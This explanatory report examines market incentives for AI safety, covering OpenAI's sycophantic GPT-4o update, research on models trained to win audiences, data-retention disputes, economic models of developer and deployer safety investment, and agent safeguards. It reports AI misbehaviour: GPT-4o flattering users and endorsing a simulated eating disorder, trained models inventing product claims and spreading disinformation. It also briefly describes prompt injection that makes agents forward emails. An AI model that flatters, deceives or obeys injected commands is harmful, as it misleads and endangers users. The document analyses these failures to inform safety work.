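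OpenAI examined the new version in several ways before release:

- Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. None of those used to decide on a launch measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.
- In comparison tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. These tests use ratings, direct preferences between answers and patterns of use.
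- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report flattery.

A few experts were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because the numbers were favourable and the signals from users were positive. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all its intended users the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account. The new version did more than pay compliments. It also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate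 the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been in wide use for about four days.

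User approval therefore affected several factors in the count of harmful events. Ratings used in training helped make flattery more common (*r*), and the comparison tests helped the fault remain until release (*s*). Users then complained, which helped keep the number of days until repair (*d*) low. The two reactions may differ partly because a compliment that is welcome once can become irritating when repeated. In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

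Complaints are an unreliable safeguard, though. Many people noticed this version's flattery because it was so heavy. A slightly subtler version might have won the same comparison tests without drawing complaints, and users whose delusions a model confirms may be the least likely to object.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when comparison tests look good. It also promised to test for flattery before release and to give more weight to experts' impressions. In effect, the company promised to override its customers' measured preferences when it has reason to think those preferences will harm them.

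That may be expensive, even for developers that earn most of their money from businesses. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic's share prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. A model that makes a good first impression on individuals can therefore lead to business sales later.

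### What happens when models train to win

User ratings were one of several influences on the GPT-4o update. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when success with an audience guides training. They took two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had them sell electronic goods, campaign for political candidates and post about news events on social media.

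In the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two competing pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers, each with a personal background, who commented on the pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the first model to produce the pitch that most of the customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tasks worked the same way.

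Afterwards, the trained models competed against their original versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. GPT-4o checked their messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results for the version that used customers' comments. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests instead of the 50% expected between equal opponents.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
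|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

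Populist language in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased for both models. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama, which spread less disinformation on social media after training.

A small change in wording can make an ad deceptive. In one example, the original model's ad for a watch case didn't mention its material. After the first kind of training, the ad promoted the case's "high-quality materials". After the second, it described the case as silicone, which appeared nowhere in the product description.

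The headline percentages make the effect look larger than it was. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. That increase is substantial, but the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is only about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama model's pitches three times and found false claims in 1.8% to 2.5% of them, so an increase to 2.6% may be little more than noise. The paper's summary also pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods. For example, the 6.3% rise in sales came from one kind of training and the 14% rise in deception from the other.

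A different simulated audience changed some of the results. When audience members were described only by age, income and similar details instead of a life story, training still improved the models' success. Populist language still rose by an average of 19%, and false product claims by 18%. But disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition therefore depends on what the audience responds to, so it is hard to apply any particular figure to a real market.

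El and Zou tested the Llama sales model on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained model's description 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated buyers can predict which pitch people will like, but it isn't evidence that lying sells, because the test didn't examine whether the false claims won people over. A trained pitch might win because it is livelier, and the false claims might only be a side effect.

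Neither audience received a product. A real buyer might discover that the case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to train its model differently. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. The simulation is probably more realistic for elections and news, where people often choose what to believe or share without ever learning whether it was true.

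Developers can limit this kind of training on their own models. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task. The researchers found no such restriction on training models for sales or for attention on social media. Developers also can't easily prevent this training on open-weight models like the two in the experiment.

### Why safeguards can look like faults

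Customers may also penalise a developer for safeguards that work. Suppose people send a model 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 would help someone do serious harm. A filter stops 99% of the harmful requests but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones by mistake. Each day it stops 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are innocent. (These numbers are invented too.)

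The people whom the filter protects will probably never know about it, while it refuses 100,000 innocent requests a day. A customer comparing two models would reasonably count those refusals as errors. Filters can also slow down answers and add computing costs. A developer that removed the filter would please far more customers than it endangered, even if the harm from the extra 990 requests outweighed all the inconvenience.

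Competition can also improve the filter. If a developer reduces mistaken refusals from 0.1% to 0.01%, the filter refuses about 90,000 fewer harmless requests a day and still stops the 990 harmful ones. Customers notice that improvement, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for it. They would be much less likely to notice if the filter began to miss more of the harmful requests.

The American government, a customer of Anthropic, wanted the company to remove limits that mainly protected people other than the buyer. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue,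 customer relationships* (2026).

Anthropic told prospective investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" as a result, and that the government's attitude could affect its relations with commercial customers. A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of an actual loss. The finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies preparing to sell shares commonly disclose a long list of risks.

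Private customers might have reacted the other way and chosen Anthropic because it stood by its limits. The New Republic reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300% in a year, so the dispute didn't stop it from growing. But growth on that scale could hide both customers who left over the dispute and customers who came because of it. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to find out why particular customers switched, or offer buyers otherwise identical models with different safeguards and see what they would pay.

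### A safeguard that customers changed

A dispute over stored data shows customers' influence more clearly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days. The rule overrode the company's existing agreements to store nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Anthropic wanted the records so it could detect cyberattacks. A hacker can divide an attack into many requests that each look harmless. A system that deletes each request right after checking it can't connect them, so effective detection requires records kept over time and across accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company said it would not train its models on the data.

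Most of the benefit would go to the potential victims of those attacks, while customers would have to trust Anthropic with confidential information. Anthropic wrote that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

Many businesses accepted the reason for the policy but still found it difficult to use the model, especially in regulated industries. The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its employees not to use the model for work, according to a second-hand account in Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*. Large customers have considerable power in such a dispute. Two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The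 New Republic.

Competitors did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic began to retreat in September, after businesses had complained and OpenAI had offered to store no data for users of its advanced models. Anthropic promised a new system and, in the meantime, offered not to store data from eligible customers' own internal applications.

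It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the original policy. Zvi says Anthropic discusses the data problem in its prospectus, and he lists it among the likely reasons for a weak third quarter, when revenue grew by "only" 45% over three months to $16.8 billion. But he also mentions several unpopular Claude models, the strength of GPT-6 Astra and a possible seasonal dip in demand. Any of these could have sent customers elsewhere, so the revenue figure doesn't show how many left because of the stored data.

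The customers who objected also wanted a kind of safety. A law firm that sends a client's documents to an AI company risks a leak, and it will pay for protection against that. Competition is now improving this protection. OpenAI is testing a method that would hide customers' prompts and the model's replies from the company, even while the model processes them. One would expect buyers to reward safety in this way when they understand the danger and would bear the loss. But giving buyers more privacy could leave other people less protected.

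Anthropic released an early version of its compromise on November 23. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversations and decide what to do, according to Metz.

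This system preserves much of the original safeguard and may lead more businesses to use the model. It should work well when a criminal has taken over an honest customer's account. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic can't read the evidence behind the alert. An attack spread across several customers may also be harder to recognise when each holds a separate part of the record. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including investment banks, technology companies and law firms, but the future victims of an attack have no comparable way to take part.

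## Who has the incentive to pay for safety, the developer or the businesses that use its model?

If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer blames the agency, which loses goodwill and perhaps future sales. The agency could make such mistakes rarer by training the model further on its customers' questions. The developer could make them rarer for every business that uses the model, but it loses little when one agency's customer is angry.

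Tsoy uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of the AI supply chain. One developer sells access to *m* competing deployers. The deployers bear the cost of accidents and the developer bears none of it directly, so safety pays the developer only if deployers will pay more for a safer model. The firms act in a fixed order:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
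3. Each deployer chooses how much safety work to add.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and competition between them sets their prices.

Every firm tries to maximise its profit and foresees how the others will react. Tsoy therefore solves the game backwards, starting with sales and ending with the developer's investment.

### How much safety a deployer buys

Tsoy counts safety investment in training examples. A deployer's cost of producing one unit, such as one booking, is

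unit cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The developer supplies *n* training examples and the deployer adds *k*. The exponent *β* determines how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, makes the developer's examples less valuable than the deployer's, because general training suits a travel agency less well than training on its own customers' questions. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth only 100 of the deployer's.

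Each example costs the deployer *λ*, so it chooses *k* to make the following sum as small as possible:

*A* × *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* + *λ* × *k*

*A*, the sensitivity of profit to cost, is the profit a deployer loses when its unit cost rises by one dollar. If the deployer always sold 1,000 bookings at the same price, *A* would be 1,000. Under competition, *A* also depends on how many sales the deployer would lose to rivals.

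The deployer keeps adding examples until the next one saves exactly what it costs. The saving from one more example is *β* × *A* × *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^(*β*+1). Setting this equal to *λ* gives the total amount of training at which the deployer stops:

*k*ₘ = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

The developer has already supplied part of that total, so the deployer adds only the rest:

*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*)

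Suppose, with invented numbers, that *β* is 1, each example costs $1 and *A* × *b* is $100 million. Then *k*ₘ is 10,000. After 5,000 examples, the next one would save the deployer $4, so the deployer keeps adding them. After 10,000, the next one would save $1, the same as it costs, and after 20,000 it would save only 25 cents.

If the developer's training is worth 4,000 of the deployer's examples, the deployer adds 6,000. If the developer improves this to 7,000, the deployer adds only 3,000. Deployers cut back by the amount the developer adds, so the total stays at 10,000 until the developer's training alone is worth more than that. Below that point, extra work by the developer saves deployers money without making their products any safer.

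### What more competition does to safety

The number of competitors affects safety through *A*. Tsoy's formula, with *M* for the number of consumers and *γ* for how similar the deployers' products are (0 for unrelated products and 1 for identical ones), is

*A* = *M* × *q* × 2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / [(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))]

Each deployer sells *M* × *q*, where *q* is proportional to 1 / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)) and *m* is the number of deployers. If *γ* is 0.8, *β* is 1 and everything else stays fixed, *A* falls from 0.425 to 0.271, or by 36%, as the number of deployers grows from two to five. *k*ₘ falls by 20%, because it varies with the square root of *A* when *β* is 1.

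The table compares this choice with two benchmarks that Tsoy derives. Industry profit is the combined profit of the developer and the deployers. Market welfare adds the benefit consumers get from the products. The table's values are scaled so that the deployers' choice in a market of two equals 100.

| Total safety training per deployer | Two deployers | Five deployers |
|---|---|---|
| What deployers choose (*k*ₘ) | 100 | 80 |
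| What would maximise industry profit | 77 | 42 |
| What would maximise market welfare | 107 | 73 |
| Choice relative to the industry-profit level | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Choice relative to the market-welfare level | 0.94 | 1.09 |

Each product is less safe with five deployers than with two, yet the five deployers invest nearly twice as much in safety as would maximize their joint profit. Both results occur because a deployer gains from safety partly at its rivals' expense.

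If one deployer in the market of two cuts its unit cost by a cent through better safety, then for every unit it sells, it gains 1.19 cents, its rival loses 0.48 cents, and the industry gains 0.71 cents. In the market of five, the deployer gains 1.41 cents, its rivals together lose 1.03 cents, and the industry gains only 0.38 cents. More of the deployer's gain comes from taking its rivals' customers, which explains why deployers in the larger market choose a level of safety further above the one that is best for the industry. But each of them also sells 46% less, so it earns that gain on fewer units and buys less safety than a deployer in the market of two.

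In this model, more competition can therefore raise or lower safety, because it gives deployers a stronger motive to be safer than their rivals but leaves them less revenue to spend on it. When firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, they are not necessarily investing more than is best for the public. They would earn more if they all agreed to do less safety work, which is a reason to be suspicious of such agreements.

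A deployer's size also affects how much safety training it chooses. Tsoy's main results assume identical deployers, but in an extension where their costs differ, *A* is proportional to each firm's sales. If *β* is 1, a deployer that sells a quarter as much as a competitor would choose half as much safety training, even if each accident costs both firms the same. A small travel agency's chatbot might therefore still have a fault that a large travel company would train away.

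### Why the developer may do too little

If five businesses each train the same fault out of a developer's model, they pay for the same work five times. The developer could fix the fault once for all of them, so its investment becomes more valuable as it gains customers. Whether it makes that investment depends on how much of the benefit it can recover through its fees.

Tsoy assumes that each deployer negotiates with the developer while taking all the other deals as given. The two divide the gain from using the model according to the developer's bargaining power, *φ*. If *φ* is 0.5, the developer gets half the gain. But it pays the full cost of its safety work before the negotiations begin.

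Consider five deployers that each want training worth 10,000 of their own $1 examples. The developer can generate general examples for a tenth of a cent each, *ρ* is 0.5 and *φ* is 0.5. Tsoy's formulas then give these results:

| | Developer's own choice | Best for all six firms |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's examples | 1.56 million | 6.25 million |
| Developer's spending | $1,563 | $6,250 |
| Value to each deployer, in its own examples | 1,250 | 2,500 |
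| Examples each deployer adds | 8,750 | 7,500 |
| Total safety training per deployer | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spending by all six firms | $45,313 | $43,750 |

The developer invests a quarter of what would be best for the group. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they negotiate separately and have no way to arrange that. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. A developer might solve part of it by designing a safeguard together with many customers, as Anthropic did with its data storage system.

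In this example, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the deployers fill the gap. Safety suffers only if the developer would otherwise have exceeded the deployers' own safety target, which is most likely when it has many customers. Bargaining then still weakens the developer's incentive by leaving it with only part of the value it creates, but competition strengthens that incentive because deployers will also pay for safety that helps them take customers from one another. With five deployers, equal bargaining power and *γ* at 0.8, the developer's return on further safety work is about 1.8 times the industry's return but only about 60% of the return measured by market welfare.

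The results above assume a subscription, in which the deployer pays the model's computing costs plus a fixed sum. Developers often charge instead for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. This raises the deployer's unit cost, so the deployer sells less and loses customers to rivals. In the market of five, each extra dollar that reaches the developer this way costs the deployer $1.41. The developer's effective share of the benefit falls from 50% to 35%, and in the worked example it would supply about half as many examples as under a subscription.

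Bargaining also weakens the effect of making the developer legally responsible. Tsoy finds that if a court moved part of the existing accident costs from deployers to the developer, the developer would raise its fees to match and nobody's safety investment would change. That conclusion depends on firms being able to renegotiate freely, but many small deployers pay a published price that they cannot negotiate.

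### When a weak rule lowers safety

A regulator might set a minimum safety level for the finished product. In Tsoy's model, such a rule raises safety if the minimum is above the level that deployers already choose, and has no effect if it is below. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) concludes, however, that a weak rule for deployers can make the product less safe than no rule.

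The basic game has one developer and one deployer. The developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer can then raise that level. The product's revenue equals its final safety level, and the two firms split the revenue in proportions they agreed on beforehand. Each firm's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so each further step costs more than the last.

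Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the deployer raises it from 0.25 to 0.5. Now a regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the level the product already reaches. The developer can then count on a safety level of 0.49 even if it invests nothing, as long as the deployer can still make a profit. So the developer stops investing in safety, and the deployer makes the whole investment and earns almost nothing.

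The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to this case and to some other rules.

| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
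| Developer 0.50 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum for the deployer between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, although the developer still leaves most of the effort to the deployer. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this game some weak rule lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find this effect in simulations where firms invest in performance as well as safety.

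The last row shows that a rule can help the firms it restricts. Both would earn more if both did more safety work, but without a rule the deployer would break a promise to do more once the developer had done its part. Setting a minimum level of safety work for both firms makes the promise binding, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the different results to the fact that Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and don't model competition and bargaining directly. Their model does let firms bargain over revenue shares, but only before anyone invests.

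In Tsoy's model, every safety example costs the deployer the same amount, so even without a rule the deployer makes up for a developer that does too little. A weak minimum therefore gives the developer nothing new to exploit. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the deployer voluntarily adds 0.25 to safety regardless of what the developer has done, so only a rule can make it add more when the developer does less.

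The effect of stricter safety rules depends on when the firms agree on the developer's payment. In Tsoy's model, they settle the fee after the developer has done its safety work. If the developer did little, deployers would have more to do and would pay less for its model. A stricter minimum safety standard therefore never reduces the developer's investment. When the firms instead agree on revenue shares beforehand, the developer receives the same share however little it contributes.

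Which account fits better probably depends on the fault and the contract. A deployer can add examples about its own cancellation rules fairly cheaply, as Tsoy assumes. Removing a general tendency to flatter users would be much harder, so the deployer's costs might rise steeply. A long contract signed before a model's next version comes out looks more like an agreement in advance. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, so the backfiring effect is a reason to be careful with weak rules for deployers, not evidence that any existing rule has done harm.

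### What consumer harm and rival developers change

The market-welfare measure in the earlier table leaves out the uncompensated harm that accidents cause consumers. Tsoy shows in an appendix how to include it, and doing so can change whether deployers choose too much safety or too little. Suppose that training can prevent all of this harm, and that the harm is as large as the accident costs that training saves deployers. With five deployers, the safety level they choose is then 20% below the best level for welfare, instead of 9% above it.

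Counting harm to consumers doesn't always raise the optimal level of safety. Safer models reduce costs, so deployers sell more, and higher sales bring more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If those accidents are serious enough, the best response is to sell less of the product.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The formula for unit cost describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer with training. It would poorly describe the risk from a model that helps someone attack a power grid, where the damage could exceed everything the deployer owns and more training examples might not reduce the risk predictably. Tsoy further assumes that access to AI doesn't let one deployer drive the others out of business.

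Tsoy expects that adding rival developers would change the fees deployers pay but not the investment in safety, provided that switching is costly enough for developers to earn something. Deployers that can switch to a rival can negotiate lower fees, but another safety example is still worth as much to them as before. Even the threat of a new rival could take away most of a developer's profit. If the newcomer offered equal safety, a developer with equal bargaining power and subscription fees would make a profit only if it had more than two deployers as customers.

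An open-weight model could make more difference, because deployers that use one unmodified have no developer doing extra safety work for them and must each do their own. They would still reach *k*ₘ, but they would lose any additional safety that a developer with many customers might have supplied.

These extensions assume that rival developers face the same demands for safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper's setup, a well-known company risks its reputation unless its model is sufficiently safe, while a newcomer faces a looser safety requirement. Each company trains on a mixture of data, and the data that improve performance partly conflict with the data that improve safety.

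Even unlimited data can't remove the conflict between performance and safety. If *L* measures how far the two goals differ and *τ* is the company's limit on safety error, its performance error can't fall below (√*L* − √*τ*)². For example, let *L* be 1. An established company with a limit of 0.25 can't get its performance error below 0.25, however much data it collects. A newcomer with a limit of 0.36 could eventually reach 0.16, so it may match the established company's performance with much less data.

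Safety demands on leading developers can therefore make it easier for others to enter the market. Their entry may lower prices and weaken the leaders' control, but it also lets deployers choose a model that performs equally well and is less safe. A deployer that pays for its own accidents has reason to be wary of such a model. If strangers bear the harm, the newcomer simply benefits from facing looser safety demands. Tsoy's result that rivalry leaves safety unchanged doesn't account for less safe newcomers or the race to release first.

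### What an audit of the developer can achieve

Tsoy also considers a rule that requires the developer, rather than the deployers, to reach a minimum level of safety, checked by an audit. The developer then invests the larger of the required amount and the amount it would have chosen anyway. Deployers respond by cutting back their own safety work, but total safety doesn't fall.

In the earlier example with five deployers, a rule requiring 6.25 million examples would be best for the six firms as a group. They would save $1,563 in total, and their products would be exactly as safe as before. To raise safety, the regulator would have to require more than 100 million examples. Those would cost over $100,000, more than twice what all six firms previously spent on safety, and a developer facing that cost might leave the market. The result is more encouraging in Laufer and colleagues' game, where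 the deployer adds the same improvement as before, so a higher level of safety from the developer carries through to the finished product.

In 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York regulate similar developers but don't require such audits.

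The Illinois law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law covers developers outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models, so in practice it reaches every major developer in the world.

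The Illinois audit checks something different from Tsoy's. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor assesses whether the developer complies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended. That makes it harder for a company to publish a good policy and ignore it. But if the law lets developers decide how much safety to promise, it sets no minimum like Tsoy's. A developer could make its audit easier by promising less, and several leading companies have already weakened their frameworks.

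The choice of auditor may also be a problem, because developers must hire the independent auditor themselves. This gives auditors the same reason to be lenient that New York's garages have. There are few large developers to audit, so an audit firm that loses one client could lose a substantial part of this business.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to make every firm comply. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size would hardly influence whether it delayed a major release. The publicity might matter more if customers or investors took a failed audit as evidence that the company's other promises were unreliable.

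The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Tsoy's model covers failures like bad advice about a cancelled booking and excludes disasters on that scale, so it can't predict whether the Illinois audits will prevent them. But it helps explain why a legislature might begin with catastrophic risk, since deployers already have some reason to pay for fewer everyday errors and much less reason to pay to prevent disasters that mostly harm strangers.

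## Do the businesses that build on a model catch its failures or add to them?

A business that loses sales over wrong answers has a reason to prevent them, and it can often do so without retraining the model because it chooses the product's instructions, data, tools and checks. Those choices can keep a fault from reaching users or turn a minor fault into a serious one.

### How a deployer can catch a fault

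In the earlier example, a pharmacy chain uses a model that gives an adult dose for a child once in a million uses. The chain could limit the chatbot to questions about opening hours and repeat orders, and send every dosage question to a pharmacist. The model would still have the fault, but customers would no longer trigger it, though the chatbot would be less useful to them.

If the chain wants the chatbot to discuss doses, it can put filters around the model. An input filter could ask for the patient's age before the model answers, and an output filter could compare the answer with a table of safe doses. A pharmacist could then approve each answer. Suppose the filters and the pharmacist would each catch 80% of wrong doses on their own. Only 4% of wrong doses would get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% would if they miss the same cases, perhaps because the parent typed the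 wrong age.

Human approval also becomes less reliable when faults are rare. A pharmacist who approves 200 answers a day, 250 days a year, would encounter one wrong dose about every 20 years. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position will stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests. They say the business is responsible for preventing this through training and how it organises the work.

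The deployer's biggest advantage is in testing, because it knows what its customers ask. Suppose one in 1,000 questions from a pharmacy's customers concerns a child's dose, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those questions but on no others. Testing the model with 3,000 questions about children's doses would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, while testing it with 3,000 ordinary customer questions would have a 0.3% chance. The developer could run the first test just as easily if it knew about the pharmacy.

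### How a deployer can make a fault worse

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while AI agents can cause it directly. If the pharmacy lets its model change orders as well as answer questions, a wrong dose can go into the parcel before the parent has read anything. Errors are also more likely in long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step will make at least one mistake in 18% of 20-step tasks.

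Connecting a model to private data exposes that data to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the model reads. For example, a web page might contain an invisible command to forward the user's emails. A model that follows such commands can leak the emails only if the deployer has connected it to the user's accounts.

A deployer that retrains a model can undo the developer's safety work, even by accident. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied base models that a developer had trained to meet a fairness standard, such as making predictions independent of a person's sex. They show that a firm retraining the model can undo this property, though at the expense of its other goals. The developer's choice therefore constrains the later firm but doesn't guarantee that the finished product is fair. The researchers believe many other design choices have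 similar effects, but they studied only fairness.

Smaller changes can matter too, as with the pharmacy's instruction to keep answers short. A business's choice of audience also affects how much harm the same fault does. A model that sometimes flatters its users is more dangerous in an app for people with eating disorders than in a program for checking spreadsheets. The model's developer might consider the flattery acceptable on average without knowing that one of its customers had built an app for people with eating disorders.

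### What companies disclosed about their agents

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to carry out complex tasks with limited supervision, change things in its environment and handle varied work. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each product from public documents and, where possible, from demonstrations and their own user accounts. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 safety entries (56%).

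| Type of agent | Products | Example | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | HubSpot Breeze | 66% |

No company in the index that builds on another company's model had published a safety evaluation of the resulting agent. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had published evaluations of the agent itself, and all four come from companies that train their own models. Most of the other products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, apart from those of Chinese developers with their own models.

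Testing the underlying model isn't enough to show how an agent built on it will behave, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model that refuses to write a harmful message in a chat window may still send one when it runs as an agent and reads a malicious web page. Buyers who rely on the developer's test results may therefore think an agent is safer than it is.

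Information about safeguards was also patchy. The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 products, and only nine had a documented sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Seven had documented defences against prompt injection. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Twelve either gave customers no way to monitor the agent's use or only told them when they had reached a usage limit. Three products, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, had documented outside testing.

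These figures describe what companies disclose, and a company may test its product thoroughly without publishing anything. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries but received substantive comments on only four products. Some companies may also disclose little for harmless reasons. For example, sellers of business software tend to define safety as data security and legal compliance, and they publish certificates for those instead.

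Companies published ability test scores for nine products but often published no safety results for them. In those cases, a customer could compare how well the products filled in forms but not how often they leaked data while doing it.

The index also can't show how many failures the deployers' safeguards catch, because the researchers didn't test the products' behaviour. Measuring that would require comparing how the bare model and the finished product handle the same risky cases. A deployer is well placed to do this, but it has little reason to publish results that make its product look bad.

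Many businesses have begun to deploy agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Many of these businesses use tools that let them build an agent without writing code, which can make someone in a sales department responsible for its safeguards.

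### Two products built on other companies' models

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers, offers one such tool, Breeze. A business fills in a template that tells an OpenAI model what to do, and decides which actions need a person's approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when somebody changes a customer's record, can work in the background without it.

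Breeze's agents work mostly with the business's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside the business. HubSpot also uses a protective software layer called PurpleLlama and hired a firm to try to break into the product, but it has published neither the firm's methods nor its results. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it was running.

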